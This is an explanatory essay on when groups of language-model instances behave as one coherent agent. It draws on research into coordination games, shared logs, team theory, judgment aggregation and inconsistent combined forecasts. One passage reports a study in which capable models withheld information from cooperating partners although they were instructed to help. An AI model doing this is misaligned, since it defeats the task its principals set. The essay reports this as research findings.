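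| The old format is now better for the shop, but the checkout subagent's instructions promise it a higher score for using the new one | The two formats still match | The checkout page uses the new format and the shop breaks |

Changing the manual is the most revealing of these, because one subagent learns of the change and another has to act on it. The web shop failed in a similar way when the 180-day limit never reached the orchestrator from subagent B. Telling the orchestrator about the accounting software is less revealing, because an orchestrator that uses its subagents like function calls could pass by giving both the same instruction. In that case, the orchestrator alone might be the agent.

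In the promised-score case, both subagents might also move to the new format together. That would fit one agent whose preferences had shifted a little, as a country's preferences shift when some of its citizens change their minds.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game in which language model agents lost nothing by helping each other and were instructed to help. They automated one side of the communication to tell whether an agent failed because it didn't cooperate or because it wasn't competent enough. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it, and small incentives for sharing improved their results. A single agent pursuing the group's goal would have shared useful information without those incentives.

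A group that passes the causal test under best response is coherent by definition, at least over the changes the experimenter tried, because the single agent in the simple model maximizes expected utility. Researchers therefore can't use the test to select agents for a study of whether agents become coherent, but they could use it to measure how coherent a whole system is and whether that changes over time.

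### Synergy and a guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a test that doesn't require a utility function. It measures whether the members' combined behavior gives information about the group's future that no single member's behavior gives.

Information is redundant if several parts each carry it, as when two thermometers in the same room give nearly the same reading. It is unique if only one part carries it, and synergistic if you can get it only by combining the parts. For example, in a hallway with a light switch at each end, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you work out whether the light is on, but knowing both positions lets you work it out for certain.

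In Riedl's experiment, groups of ten instances of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, played a guessing game. Each instance guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden number. The instances couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many players there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose the hidden number is 247. If all ten instances guess 25, the total is 250, which is too high. If they all go down to 24, the total is 240, which is too low. They can win if seven of them guess 25 and three guess 24, but they have no way to agree on who guesses which number.

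Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The plain groups got the rules and advice to keep guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona groups, each instance also got a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who lives in Berlin. The theory-of-mind groups got personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement it.

Groups in all three conditions showed signs of synergy. One test measured whether two instances' current guesses jointly predicted their next ones, and about 32% of groups passed it individually. Another measured whether the group's error predicted its next error better than the separate guesses did. Only about 3.5% of groups passed this second test individually, when 5% would pass by chance, so its evidence depends on the pooled result for all groups, which was highly significant.

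The guesses of three instances, taken together, reliably predicted the group's later error only in the theory-of-mind groups. Members of these groups also took on the most distinct roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others. In one of the stricter checks, Riedl compared the groups with simulated players that searched independently, and only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy beyond that baseline.

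Yet they did not win significantly more often than the other groups. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs members who are aligned on the goal and contribute different things.

Some failures occurred because instances could not see other players' guesses. Instances of Qwen3, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes learned that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, then reasoned in circles because there is no whole number in between. They missed the likely explanation that other players had changed their guesses. Riedl reduced the problem by telling them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

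Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared language models playing this game with earlier data on human groups of 2 to 17 players. When players learned how far off the total was, human groups corrected about 77% of the error on average, while groups of language models changed their total by about 139% of the error, overshooting the target. In the largest human groups, 19% of players kept the same guess all game, so the others had fewer changing guesses to adjust to. No language model did this in any condition.

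Human groups also improved more reliably from game to game. But when small groups learned only whether the total was too high or too low, the best model needed fewer rounds than the humans, averaging 6.65 compared with 9.29. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

### Synergy without a goal or coherence

The hallway switches have as much synergy as two parts can have, but nobody would say they have a goal. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, because simple contagion can also produce it. The plain groups showed synergy but did not settle into stable coordination. Testing whether a group has a goal would require changing what counts as success, or what the group's actions lead to, and seeing whether the group adapts.

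Synergy doesn't show coherence either, as the web shop's refunds illustrate. In a hypothetical group of such shops, half allow refunds for a year and half for 90 days. Half of the payment providers refuse refunds after 180 days, and the other half never refuse them. If shops and providers are paired at random, their rules conflict in a quarter of cases, and confirming a conflict requires knowing both rules. Together, subagent A's and subagent B's findings carry 0.81 bits of information about whether the rules conflict, where one bit is the information in the answer to a fifty-fifty question.

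Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, work through a case with the same mathematical form and find that 0.31 of the 0.81 bits are synergistic. This synergy exists even if no instance compares the two findings and the system then promises refunds that the provider will refuse.

The amount of synergy also depends on how one defines redundancy. Riedl and Rosas discuss another common definition, in which the redundant information is whatever the less informative part carries. Under that definition, the same case has 0.50 bits of synergy. They argue that researchers should call a system's behavior emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They also want researchers to state which parts, target, time interval and definition of redundancy they chose, and to check whether the result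 holds under other choices. To find out what caused the synergy, researchers have to change something at random, as Riedl did with the instructions in the guessing game.

According to Riedl and Rosas, perfectly synchronized copies can provide only redundant information. Instances with the same weights can still produce synergy if their contexts differ, as A's and B's did. But a group doesn't need synergy to act as one agent. Suppose ten identical instances play the guessing game and always make the same guess. If the hidden number is 250, they all guess 25 and win. If an experimenter changes it to 310, they try 25, then 38, then 31, and win again. As long as the number is a multiple of ten, a one-agent model predicts everything they do, even though each instance's guesses add no information to the others'.

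## What shared memory and task logs do for unity

Ten identical instances that always make the same guesses can act as one agent without communicating. But most tasks require instances to do different things that fit together, and for that they need some information in common.

### What has to match

Suppose one instance rewrites the web shop's checkout page while another rewrites its payment code. To work as one agent would, they need the same goal, which here is to take card payments through the new provider. They need the same facts wherever their parts meet, such as whether prices are in dollars or cents, and a plan that assigns each its part. They also need to weigh the things the owner values in the same way. If one instance would make customers wait an extra half-second to prevent one failed payment in a thousand and the other wouldn't, they will make opposite choices, which wastes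 money if they share a budget.

| What has to match | How a log can supply it | How that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Every assignment includes the owner's request word for word | An instance gets a paraphrase that omits a condition |
| Facts | Instances record findings with a date and a source | An instance acts on an entry that has since changed |
| Plan | Each task has an owner, a status and a list of tasks it depends on | Two instances claim the same task |
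| Exchange rate | A written rule, such as never to risk a double charge for the sake of speed | Nobody writes the rule, so each instance uses its own |

An instance makes a stale read when it acts on information that is out of date. Text it has read stays in its context even after another instance edits the source file. If the checkout instance reads at 10:00 that prices are in dollars, and the payment instance switches to cents at 10:05, the checkout page may still send 40 for a $40 order, and the customer would then pay 40 cents.

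Simultaneous writes can corrupt the log. Suppose two instances read that 12 tests pass. Each gets a different test to pass and writes 13, but the correct count is 14. As Anthropic points out, engineers have long had fixes for this. Locking lets only one instance write at a time, versioning lets the software reject an edit based on an old copy, and partitioning gives each instance its own files.

These fixes protect only what instances write down, and a summary can omit doubts as well as facts. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence.

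The hardest omissions to prevent are choices that an instance doesn't notice it is making. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made these choices central to his 2025 post "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Cognition / Devin*, a guide to the post, describes his example of building a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. Each subagent does roughly what it was assigned, but one builds a background that looks like Super Mario and another builds a bird that neither matches the background nor moves like the original. A final instance then has to combine them.

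*Context Engineering* (2025) quotes Yan's remedy, which is to share "full agent traces, not just individual messages". That would let the second subagent see which style the first had chosen. But if the two work at the same time, neither has a finished choice for the other to read.

### One payoff, different information

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of groups like this in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They define a team as a group whose members all want the same outcome but have different information. They study what rule each member should follow, given what that member will be able to see, and how much the team would gain if members told each other more.

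Suppose the shop has a website and a phone app, each run by a separate instance. Tonight each instance must decide whether to move its checkout to the new provider, whose service has a 60% chance of working. Each checkout that moves earns the shop $100 if the service works and loses the shop $100 if it's down. If only one checkout moves, the owner also pays $50 to reconcile two sets of accounts. The website instance can see the provider's status page, which is always right, but the app instance can't.

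| Joint policy | Service works (60%) | Service is down (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither moves | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Both move | +$200 | −$200 | +$40 |
| Website follows the status page, app stays | +$50 | $0 | +$30 |
| Website follows the status page, app moves | +$200 | −$150 | +$60 |
| Both follow the status page, which takes a message | +$200 | $0 | +$120 |

Without a message, the best policy is for the website instance to follow the status page and the app instance to move regardless. On a night when the service is down, the website instance is certain it is down, while the app instance still gives it a 60% chance of working. They act on these conflicting beliefs, and the shop loses $150. But a single planner who knew in advance what each instance would be able to see would have chosen the same policy. Both instances started from the same 60% and used the same values, and only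 their evidence differed. So a difference in belief is not enough to make a system incoherent.

The message would be worth $60 a night on average, so the instances should share the status page if doing so costs less than that. The web shop's refund failure looks worse by this standard, because subagent B could have mentioned the 180-day limit in one line of its report at almost no cost.

Information can also be useless to a member whose partner lacks it. If reconciling the accounts cost $150 instead of $50, both instances would do best, without a message, to move every time. The website instance should then move its checkout even when it knows the service is down, because they would lose $200 if both moved and $250 if only the app moved.

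With two instances and one decision each, anyone can find the best policy by listing every option. But the list grows very quickly with more decisions. If an instance makes ten yes-or-no decisions and learns one yes-or-no fact between each decision and the next, it can face 1,023 different situations and has 2^1023 possible policies. A team of two such instances has the square of that number, or 2^2046.

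Daniel Bernstein and two fellow computer scientists proved in 2000 that when members see different things, finding the best joint policy over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two members. The problem is therefore among the hardest whose solutions a computer could check in exponential time, and no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If members could share everything they saw instantly and without using any resources, the team would face the same problem as one planner with incomplete information, which is also hard, but which most researchers believe is easier.

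So even a very capable orchestrator can't always work out the best division of labor in advance. Perfect coordination is too strict a standard for calling a system one agent, and a single planner can't always meet the equivalent standard either. But the theorem is about the worst cases, and many real tasks are far easier. Carlini's 16 instances needed to know very little about each other while fixing separate tests.

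### Shared estimates of value

When instances work one after another, the result that matters may come long after most of them have ended. They can still work toward it if they share a table that lists the estimated best final result still reachable from each stage.

Suppose the shop's move to the new provider takes three days, with a new instance each day. On Monday, the instance can either copy the customer records or switch the checkout.

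| Stage | What can come next | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, nothing changed | Records copied, or checkout switched | $9,000 |
| Tuesday, records copied | Complete move, or move abandoned | $9,000 |
| Tuesday, checkout switched | Move with lost records, or move abandoned | $5,000 |
| Wednesday, complete move | The end | $9,000 |
| Wednesday, move abandoned | The end | $5,000 |
| Wednesday, move with lost records | The end | $4,000 |

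Monday's instance compares the two stages it could leave for Tuesday and chooses the more valuable one, so it copies the records. Tuesday's instance chooses the same way and completes the move. The shop gets the best result available without either instance having to plan the whole sequence of steps.

This works because the value of every stage before the end equals the highest value among the stages that can come next, which is a simple form of the Bellman equation. When chance is involved, each option's value is an average weighted by probability. If the equation holds throughout the table and the final entries match what the owner wants, an instance that looks only one step ahead will always choose the step that leads to the best final result.

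Suppose an instance raises the value of "checkout switched" to $12,000 because sales jumped during an hour's trial. Monday's instance will then switch the checkout first, after which the shop can get at most $5,000. Another instance could catch this error without knowing the owner's goal or reading the rest of the table, since a stage that leads only to $4,000 or $5,000 can't be worth $12,000. The check is the same for every goal because the goal affects only the final entries. Instances with limited context can therefore check a large table for coherence a few entries at a time.

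A consistent table can still serve the wrong goal if its final entries are wrong. The table also works best when instances take turns, because instances that act at the same time, like those for the website and the app, need values for combinations of actions. The check is informative only if the goal concerns the final result. If instances could also value each step for its own sake, some set of values would fit any series of choices.

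### Searching and coding

Shared state has worked best where instances mainly read. The Decoder reports that in tests of Anthropic's research feature, a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The subagents could divide up the companies, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed. Finding one company's directors seldom affects the search for another's, so the subagents had little to tell each other.

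The subagents also let the system use more computing power. Anthropic estimates, in passages quoted by Willison, that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of finding obscure information online. The 90.2% therefore reflects both dividing the work and using more tokens. Anthropic also warned that such systems are a poor fit for tasks in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research does.

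Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* also expects large gains only on tasks whose parts need little shared context, but argues that most economically relevant tasks can be split into such parts.

Cognition revised its advice in April 2026, saying that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now works, "where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded." In these systems, one instance makes all the changes and the others advise it. Because the unwritten choices all come from that instance, they are less likely to clash.

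One of the advisers is a reviewer that checks Devin's code. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, and that 58% of them are severe. Cognition deliberately gives the reviewer none of Devin's context. The reviewer has to work backward from the code, so it can flag what Devin accepted without checking, including mistakes in the user's instructions. It also reasons better because its context is shorter. Devin, which has the user's instructions, then decides which objections to act on.

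Cognition has also returned to dividing up large jobs. Its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a coordinator that assigns pieces of work to other Devins, each on its own virtual machine, and resolves conflicts between their results. ZenML lists some problems that Cognition still considers open. One of them, which the web shop had with refunds, is how a subagent can report a discovery that should change what the others are doing.

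According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 types of failure from 150 records of multi-agent runs, with guidance from expert annotators. The annotators' agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the full dataset contains 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks, labeled by a language model. The failures fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results.

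Cemri and colleagues also tried some repairs, which helped modestly. *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems* reports that better prompts raised one system's accuracy on math problems from 84.3% to 89%, and that a better structure raised another's accuracy on programming problems from 89.6% to 91.5%. Cemri and colleagues argue, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that more capable models won't be enough, because even groups of sophisticated individuals fail if their organization is flawed. But they studied systems from 2025 or earlier, and a catalogue of failures can't show whether a single instance would have done better.

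### One instance with the same budget

A fair comparison has to give the single instance as much computing power as the team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies and found that the choice of comparison often determines the result. The clearest case is a study by Choi and colleagues. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five instances 71.5%, and a simple majority vote among five separate answers 74.7%. The five debaters had already given such answers before they began to debate, so the debate used more computation than the vote and was less accurate.

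*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring collaboration by dividing a team's performance by the best that a single agent achieves with the same resources. A ratio above 1 is a gain from working together, and the debaters' ratio is at most 0.96.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that teams did 4.2 percentage points worse on average across eight studies that compared them with repeated sampling or with a matched budget. Teams did worse on average in each of the eight. A ninth study, which used another type of comparison, favored the team.

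*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. With an equal number of model calls, optimization raised the team's success rate by 11.2 percentage points and a single agent's by 9.7, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even when the team used two to three times as much computing power as the single agent, it only matched the single agent's performance.

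How a task divides up affects performance more than the number of agents does. ZURB's *Five agents is not a strategy* describes a Google Research comparison of 180 setups. Every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on tasks that required reasoning in sequence, but some did up to 81% better on tasks that could run in parallel.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi helps explain this by proving that messages between instances can add information about the answer only if some instances have evidence that others lack, as subagents A and B did. When all instances see the same evidence, discussion can still help by giving them more time to reason, but one instance could use that time too.

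Even with shared memory, the instances have to recognize what matters, pass it on and combine it correctly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a four-option multiple-choice question among instances of an open-weight model. After discussing the evidence, they did worse than instances that received irrelevant messages, and worse than random guessing.

These comparisons measure performance, not agency. A company can be an agent even if one gifted employee would have done the job better alone. But the comparisons suggest that a single context often combines information more reliably than messages and logs do.

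### What identical weights add

According to O'Reilly's *Why Multi-Agent Systems Need Memory Engineering*, developers typically build a team from instances of the same model that differ only in their prompts. These instances have the same habits, so each can often predict another by considering what it would do itself. This can make up for a missing log entry. Suppose two instances must each name the same file without consulting each other, and the model picks the more obvious of two names 90% of the time. Their choices will match 82% of the time.

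The same habits are a problem when the copies need to do different things. If the two files had to have different names, the copies would succeed only 18% of the time. Carlini's 16 instances had this problem with the Linux kernel, when they all fixed the same bug. Copies need something outside the weights to tell them apart, such as a number, a role or a claimed task.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss a bug 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If their mistakes always coincide, the second and third reviewers add nothing. Cognition's reviewer falls in between. It finds bugs in code that the same model wrote, so some of the writer's mistakes must come from its context or from chance, and a fresh instance can avoid those. The reviewer is more likely to miss mistakes that come from the weights,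 which it shares with the writer.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested whether discussion helps more when the models differ. Three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each estimated how many disks were in a photographed jar. They were then asked to agree on a number in a chat room, over up to ten rounds of messages of about seven words. The number they agreed on had about 16% less squared error, on a logarithmic scale, than the average of their three opening estimates.

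When Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues replaced the mixed group with three copies of one model, discussion brought no significant improvement, whichever model they used. Copies also showed no significant improvement from discussion when they rated machine-learning papers. Mixed groups also gained from discussion when they looked for sabotage by another AI and forecast World Cup matches, but the researchers didn't test copies on those tasks.

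All three models saw the same photograph, so by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's result, no message could add evidence about the jar. But different weights contain different knowledge and reasoning habits, so one model may detect an error that another would repeat. A copy can mostly provide only another attempt by the same model.

Three copies of Google's model estimated the disks more accurately than the mixed group did, so a mixed group isn't always the better choice. But the best model changed with the task. Google's was the most accurate on the jar and the football, and the least accurate on the papers and the sabotage. A developer who doesn't know in advance which model will be best can use a mixed group to reduce the risk of relying on a poor one. These were small, cheap models, and stronger ones may behave differently.

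Discussion can also make a group less accurate. Suppose 80% of instances start with the right answer. In each round, 30% of the wrong instances change to the right answer, and 10% of the right instances change to a wrong one. In the first round, the group gains 6 percentage points and loses 8, so its accuracy falls to 78%. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model, discussion at these rates helps only groups that start below 75%.

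Developers therefore face a trade-off between using copies of one model, which are more likely to agree on choices that nobody writes down, and using different models, which are more likely to catch each other's errors but need a fuller log to keep their work consistent. Agreement among copies is also weak evidence that they are right. If three copies all give the same wrong number of disks, a check for contradictions won't find the error.

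## How coherent parts make an incoherent whole

Even if every instance in a system is consistent, their combined outputs can be contradictory. This is compositional incoherence. It can arise when instances vote on the same questions or divide the questions among themselves.

### Three consistent votes and an inconsistent majority

Suppose three instances vote on whether the web shop should switch to its new payment provider tonight. All three accept the rule that it should switch if and only if the new code is ready and the provider's service is stable.

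| Instance | Is the code ready? | Is the service stable? | Switch tonight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each instance follows the rule. But according to the majority, the code is ready, the service is stable and the shop should not switch, which breaks the rule.

Legal scholars first noticed this problem, called the discursive dilemma, in courts with several judges. One majority can find that a contract was valid, another that the defendant's conduct breached it, and a third that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit (2002) give a more extreme example in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, in which three workers vote on giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. Yet all three workers vote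 against buying the device, because each rejects a different one of these claims.

List and Pettit proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more members whose questions include two separate propositions, such as "the code is ready" and "the service is stable", as well as the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim. Each member takes a side on every question, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from its other answers. No rule for combining the members' answers can guarantee that the group's answers meet the same standard if the rule also satisfies three conditions:

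- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of consistent answers that the members might give.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member gave which answers.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

For three members, the votes on the payment provider prove this. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, and it must count in the same way for every proposition. Switching has one supporter and not switching has two. The group must accept exactly one of these, and it contradicts itself whichever it accepts. If it accepts whatever has two supporters, it accepts that the code is ready, that the service is stable and that the shop should not switch. If it accepts whatever has one supporter and rejects whatever has two, it decides to switch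 while denying that the code is ready.

### What an orchestrator with the last word gives up

If an orchestrator's answers always become the system's answers, whatever the other instances think, the system gives up anonymity. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) reports a later proof that if a group drops anonymity and keeps the other conditions, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which one member's answers always decide. Giving the orchestrator extra votes would therefore not be enough to guarantee coherent answers under those conditions.

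Suppose the orchestrator has two votes and three subagents have one each, so a majority is three. The orchestrator and subagent A think the code is ready, the orchestrator and subagent B think the service is stable, and only the orchestrator believes both. Each premise passes with three votes, but switching, which depends on both, gets only the orchestrator's two votes and fails.

The orchestrator could also accept the votes and intervene only when they conflict. As List and Pettit point out, this gives up systematicity as well as anonymity, because the answer to one question then depends on the votes about others. Or the orchestrator could hold votes only on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results, which keeps anonymity but gives up systematicity. In the workers' case, this procedure would impose a sacrifice that every worker voted against.

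Majority voting is safe for some groups because their members' views are similar enough. For example, the members may be able to stand in a single line where, on every question, everyone who answers yes is on one side of everyone who answers no. If their number is odd, the majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, who is consistent. Majority voting is also safe if the questions are simple enough. According to List, a majority can contradict itself only if the questions include three or more propositions that are inconsistent together but consistent once any one is removed. Three reviewers who vote only on whether to merge a change therefore face no dilemma.

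Giving one member the final say makes a system only as consistent as that member, and only on the questions that member considers. The web shop's orchestrator had the final say but never considered refunds.

### Four forecasters and a total of 2.50

In the vote on the payment provider, every instance answered every question. Orchestrators more often divide the questions among instances. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) examines how this affects probabilities.

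In one test, the question was which kind of US AI startup would have the largest stock market launch in 2026. The possible answers were infrastructure, model developers, applications and anything else. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 1. Four models each received one outcome as a separate yes-or-no question, with no information about the other three.

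| Forecaster | Its probability | What it would pay for a ticket worth $10 if its outcome happens | Nearest consistent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | $3.90 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.73 | $7.30 | 0.355 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 | $6.70 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.71 | $7.10 | 0.335 |
| Total | 2.50 | $25.00 | 1.00 |

Anyone who sold the system all four tickets would collect $25 and pay out $10. No forecaster is open to such a Dutch book by itself, because each answers only one question and has no other answer to contradict.

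Kotawala measures this kind of failure with the compositional residual, the distance between the system's probabilities and the nearest consistent set:

ε = √((p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²)

The p's are the system's probabilities and the q's are the nearest consistent ones. For a partition, subtracting the same amount from every p usually gives the q's. Here that amount is 0.375, so the residual is √(4 × 0.375²) = 0.75. If one part of the system answers several questions, Kotawala first makes its answers consistent with each other, so any remaining residual must come from combining the parts.

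Whenever the residual is above zero, a Dutch book exists against the system but not against any of its parts. For the types of question Kotawala tested, the guaranteed loss on tickets that pay $1 is at most √n times the residual, where n is the number of questions. In this example the limit is √4 × 0.75 = $1.50, and the system would lose the full amount, or $15 if the tickets paid $10.

### When consistent parts are enough

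Kotawala proves a theorem about systems in which each question belongs to one part and the system only collects the answers. In these systems, consistent parts guarantee a consistent whole if and only if no logical constraint connects questions that belong to different parts. If one forecaster handles all four kinds of company and another handles the weather in Paris, checking each forecaster separately is enough. If the four kinds of company are split between forecasters, some sets of answers will pass every separate check and still be inconsistent together.

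The web shop's two refund rules were connected in this way, because the shop can't promise refunds for longer than the provider allows. The theorem doesn't imply that a conflict will occur. If the shop had happened to limit refunds to 90 days, the two rules would have been consistent without anyone comparing them.

### How often it happens

Kotawala measured how often the parts conflict, using 469 sets of related questions from a benchmark of forecasters' consistency and from the prediction market Polymarket. Kotawala randomly assigned each question in a set to one of the four models in the table above. Doing this four times gave 1,876 combined sets. Each model's own answers to a full set had already been made consistent, so any inconsistency came from combining answers from different models.

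| Relation between the questions | What consistency requires | Combined sets that were inconsistent | Mean residual when one model gives all the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | The probabilities add up to 1 | 94% | 0.058 |
| Negation | "It happens" and "it doesn't" add up to 1 | 66% | 0.025 |
| Disjunction | "A or B" is at least as likely as either one, and no likelier than their sum | 43% | 0.040 |
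| Conjunction | "A and B" is no likelier than either one, and at least their sum minus 1 | 33% | 0.019 |

Partitions and negations failed more often because their probabilities have to add up to an exact total, while the other two relations allow a range. In the worst case, Claude gave an 84% probability that something would happen and Llama an 89% probability that it wouldn't.

Kotawala also derived a formula for how large the residual should be. For a partition, the expected square of the residual is the variance among the models' answers to each question, averaged over the questions, so the more the models disagree, the more inconsistent their combined answers will be. The measured values were within 7% of the prediction for three of the relations and 17% below it for conjunctions.

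Using a single model reduces the disagreement but doesn't end it. When Kotawala replaced the four models with four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, between 22% and 60% of the residual remained, depending on the relation. Copies with identical weights can therefore contradict each other when each supplies part of an answer, even if each copy's full set of answers is consistent.

Stronger models also reduced the residual without removing it. Kotawala repeated the partition test with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Their combined answers were inconsistent in 97.8% of cases, slightly more often than the weaker models' answers, but the mean residual was 39% smaller (0.072 versus 0.118). More than half of the residuals were below 0.05. The share of inconsistent cases is a harsh measure for partitions because totals of 1.01 and 2.50 both count as failures.

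On some questions, the forecasters' probabilities added up to nearly 1 even when each forecaster saw only its own outcome. For the winner of the 2028 US presidential election, three models' probabilities added up to 1.02. Kotawala notes that such questions either have only two realistic outcomes or have an answer that the training data strongly suggests. Forecasters that have learned similar things can be nearly consistent on these questions without communicating. The largest residuals came from newer subjects, such as which company would lead an AI benchmark at the end of the year.

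### Showing the forecasters more

If forecasters contradict each other because each sees only its own question, showing them the other questions should help. Kotawala tested this on 20 partitions. In one condition, each forecaster saw only its assigned outcome. In the other, it also saw the full list of outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must sum to 1, and the other forecasters' answers from the first condition. The mean residual fell from 0.519 to 0.298. Sixteen partitions improved, three got worse, and none became fully consistent.

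This supports the explanation but doesn't show which piece of information helped. The 0.519 figure is also surprisingly high, since random assignment had produced a mean residual of only 0.231 on the same partitions. Kotawala did not establish why the two differ.

A test on 100 partitions separated the effect of listing all the outcomes from the effect of stating the rule about the total. When forecasters saw only their own outcomes, the mean residual was 0.235. Listing all the outcomes reduced it to 0.090. Adding the rule reduced it further to 0.081, but chance could explain that second drop. A forecaster that sees every outcome can spread its probability over all of them before it answers, but different forecasters will still spread it differently.

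An orchestrator can help by passing on some of this context. Kotawala had Claude Haiku 4.5 choose a forecaster for each outcome and write that forecaster's instructions. On the 20 partitions, this reduced the mean residual from 0.231 to 0.113, but all 20 combined answers were still inconsistent.

### Repairs

Kotawala compared several ways to make the combined answers consistent. The starting values differ because the tests used different partitions or forecasters.

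| Repair | Partitions | Mean residual before | Mean residual after | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster searches the web | 30 | 0.260 | 0.283 | One search per forecaster |
| The prompt lists all the outcomes and the rule about the total | 100 | 0.235 | 0.081 | No extra calls |
| Another model combines the answers | 100 | 0.214 | 0.028 | One model call |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 plans, asks forecasters and submits the final answer | 100 | 0.235 | 0.009 | 4.7 requests per outcome instead of 1 |
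| GPT-5.5 does the same | 100 | 0.235 | 0 | 7.0 requests per outcome instead of 1 |
| A program computes the nearest consistent probabilities | 100 | 0.214 | 0 | About a millisecond |

Searching the web gave the forecasters more information about their own outcomes but not about each other's answers. In one case, three forecasters each had a different range for the world's population in mid-2027. All three found United Nations estimates of 8.1 to 8.2 billion, and each gave its own range a probability of about 0.7, for a total of 2.22.

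The combining model and the planners did much better because a single instance, acting as the orchestrator, had access to all the answers and decided the final ones by considering every outcome together. But the combining model made 7 of the 100 partitions worse. Most of the answers that prompting or a combining model made worse were already almost consistent, so Kotawala suggests using such repairs only when the residual is large.

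The last method in the table, projection, replaces the system's probabilities with the nearest consistent ones. If the true probabilities satisfy the constraints, projection reduces the total squared error against them by at least the square of the residual. When Kotawala compared the answers with actual outcomes, projection improved accuracy on negations, conjunctions and partitions. Accuracy on disjunctions got slightly worse, though not significantly. Kotawala suspects that a few of the outcomes recorded for disjunctions didn't fit the "or" relation.

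A single probability can still get worse while the whole set improves. In the stock market launch example, projection cut Claude's probability from 0.39 to 0.015, although Claude was the most cautious of the four. Kotawala warns that repaired answers can be confidently wrong, especially where the forecasters disagreed most.

The harm from the inconsistency depends on how the answers are used. Kotawala simulated a bettor who divided a stake in proportion to the system's probabilities. Making the probabilities consistent first raised the typical payout by about 18%. When the betting rules themselves made the probabilities consistent, the gain was under 1% and could have been due to chance.

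Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison also favors projection, because the program received the constraints in a form it could use directly, while the language models had to work them out from text. Projection can't start until someone has stated the constraints. In the web shop, nobody had written down that the shop's refund period must fit within the provider's. If someone had, one line of code could have compared the two numbers. Software can read constraints from structured outputs in which an orchestrator declares how its questions are related, but Kotawala leaves open how to recover them from ordinary transcripts.

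Most of the evidence also comes from simulated systems that assigned questions to instances at random. The tests with planners were closer to real use, but they covered only 20 and 100 partitions. All of the questions were forecasts, for which consistency has an exact definition. It's harder to measure how well two halves of a computer program fit together.

### Averaging instead of dividing

The four forecasters went wrong because they divided up connected questions. If each had instead given probabilities for all four outcomes that added up to 1, the averages would also have added up to 1. The averages would be consistent for negations, conjunctions and disjunctions too, because any average of consistent sets of probabilities is consistent. But this approach takes four times as many answers, and dividing the questions was meant to avoid that extra work.

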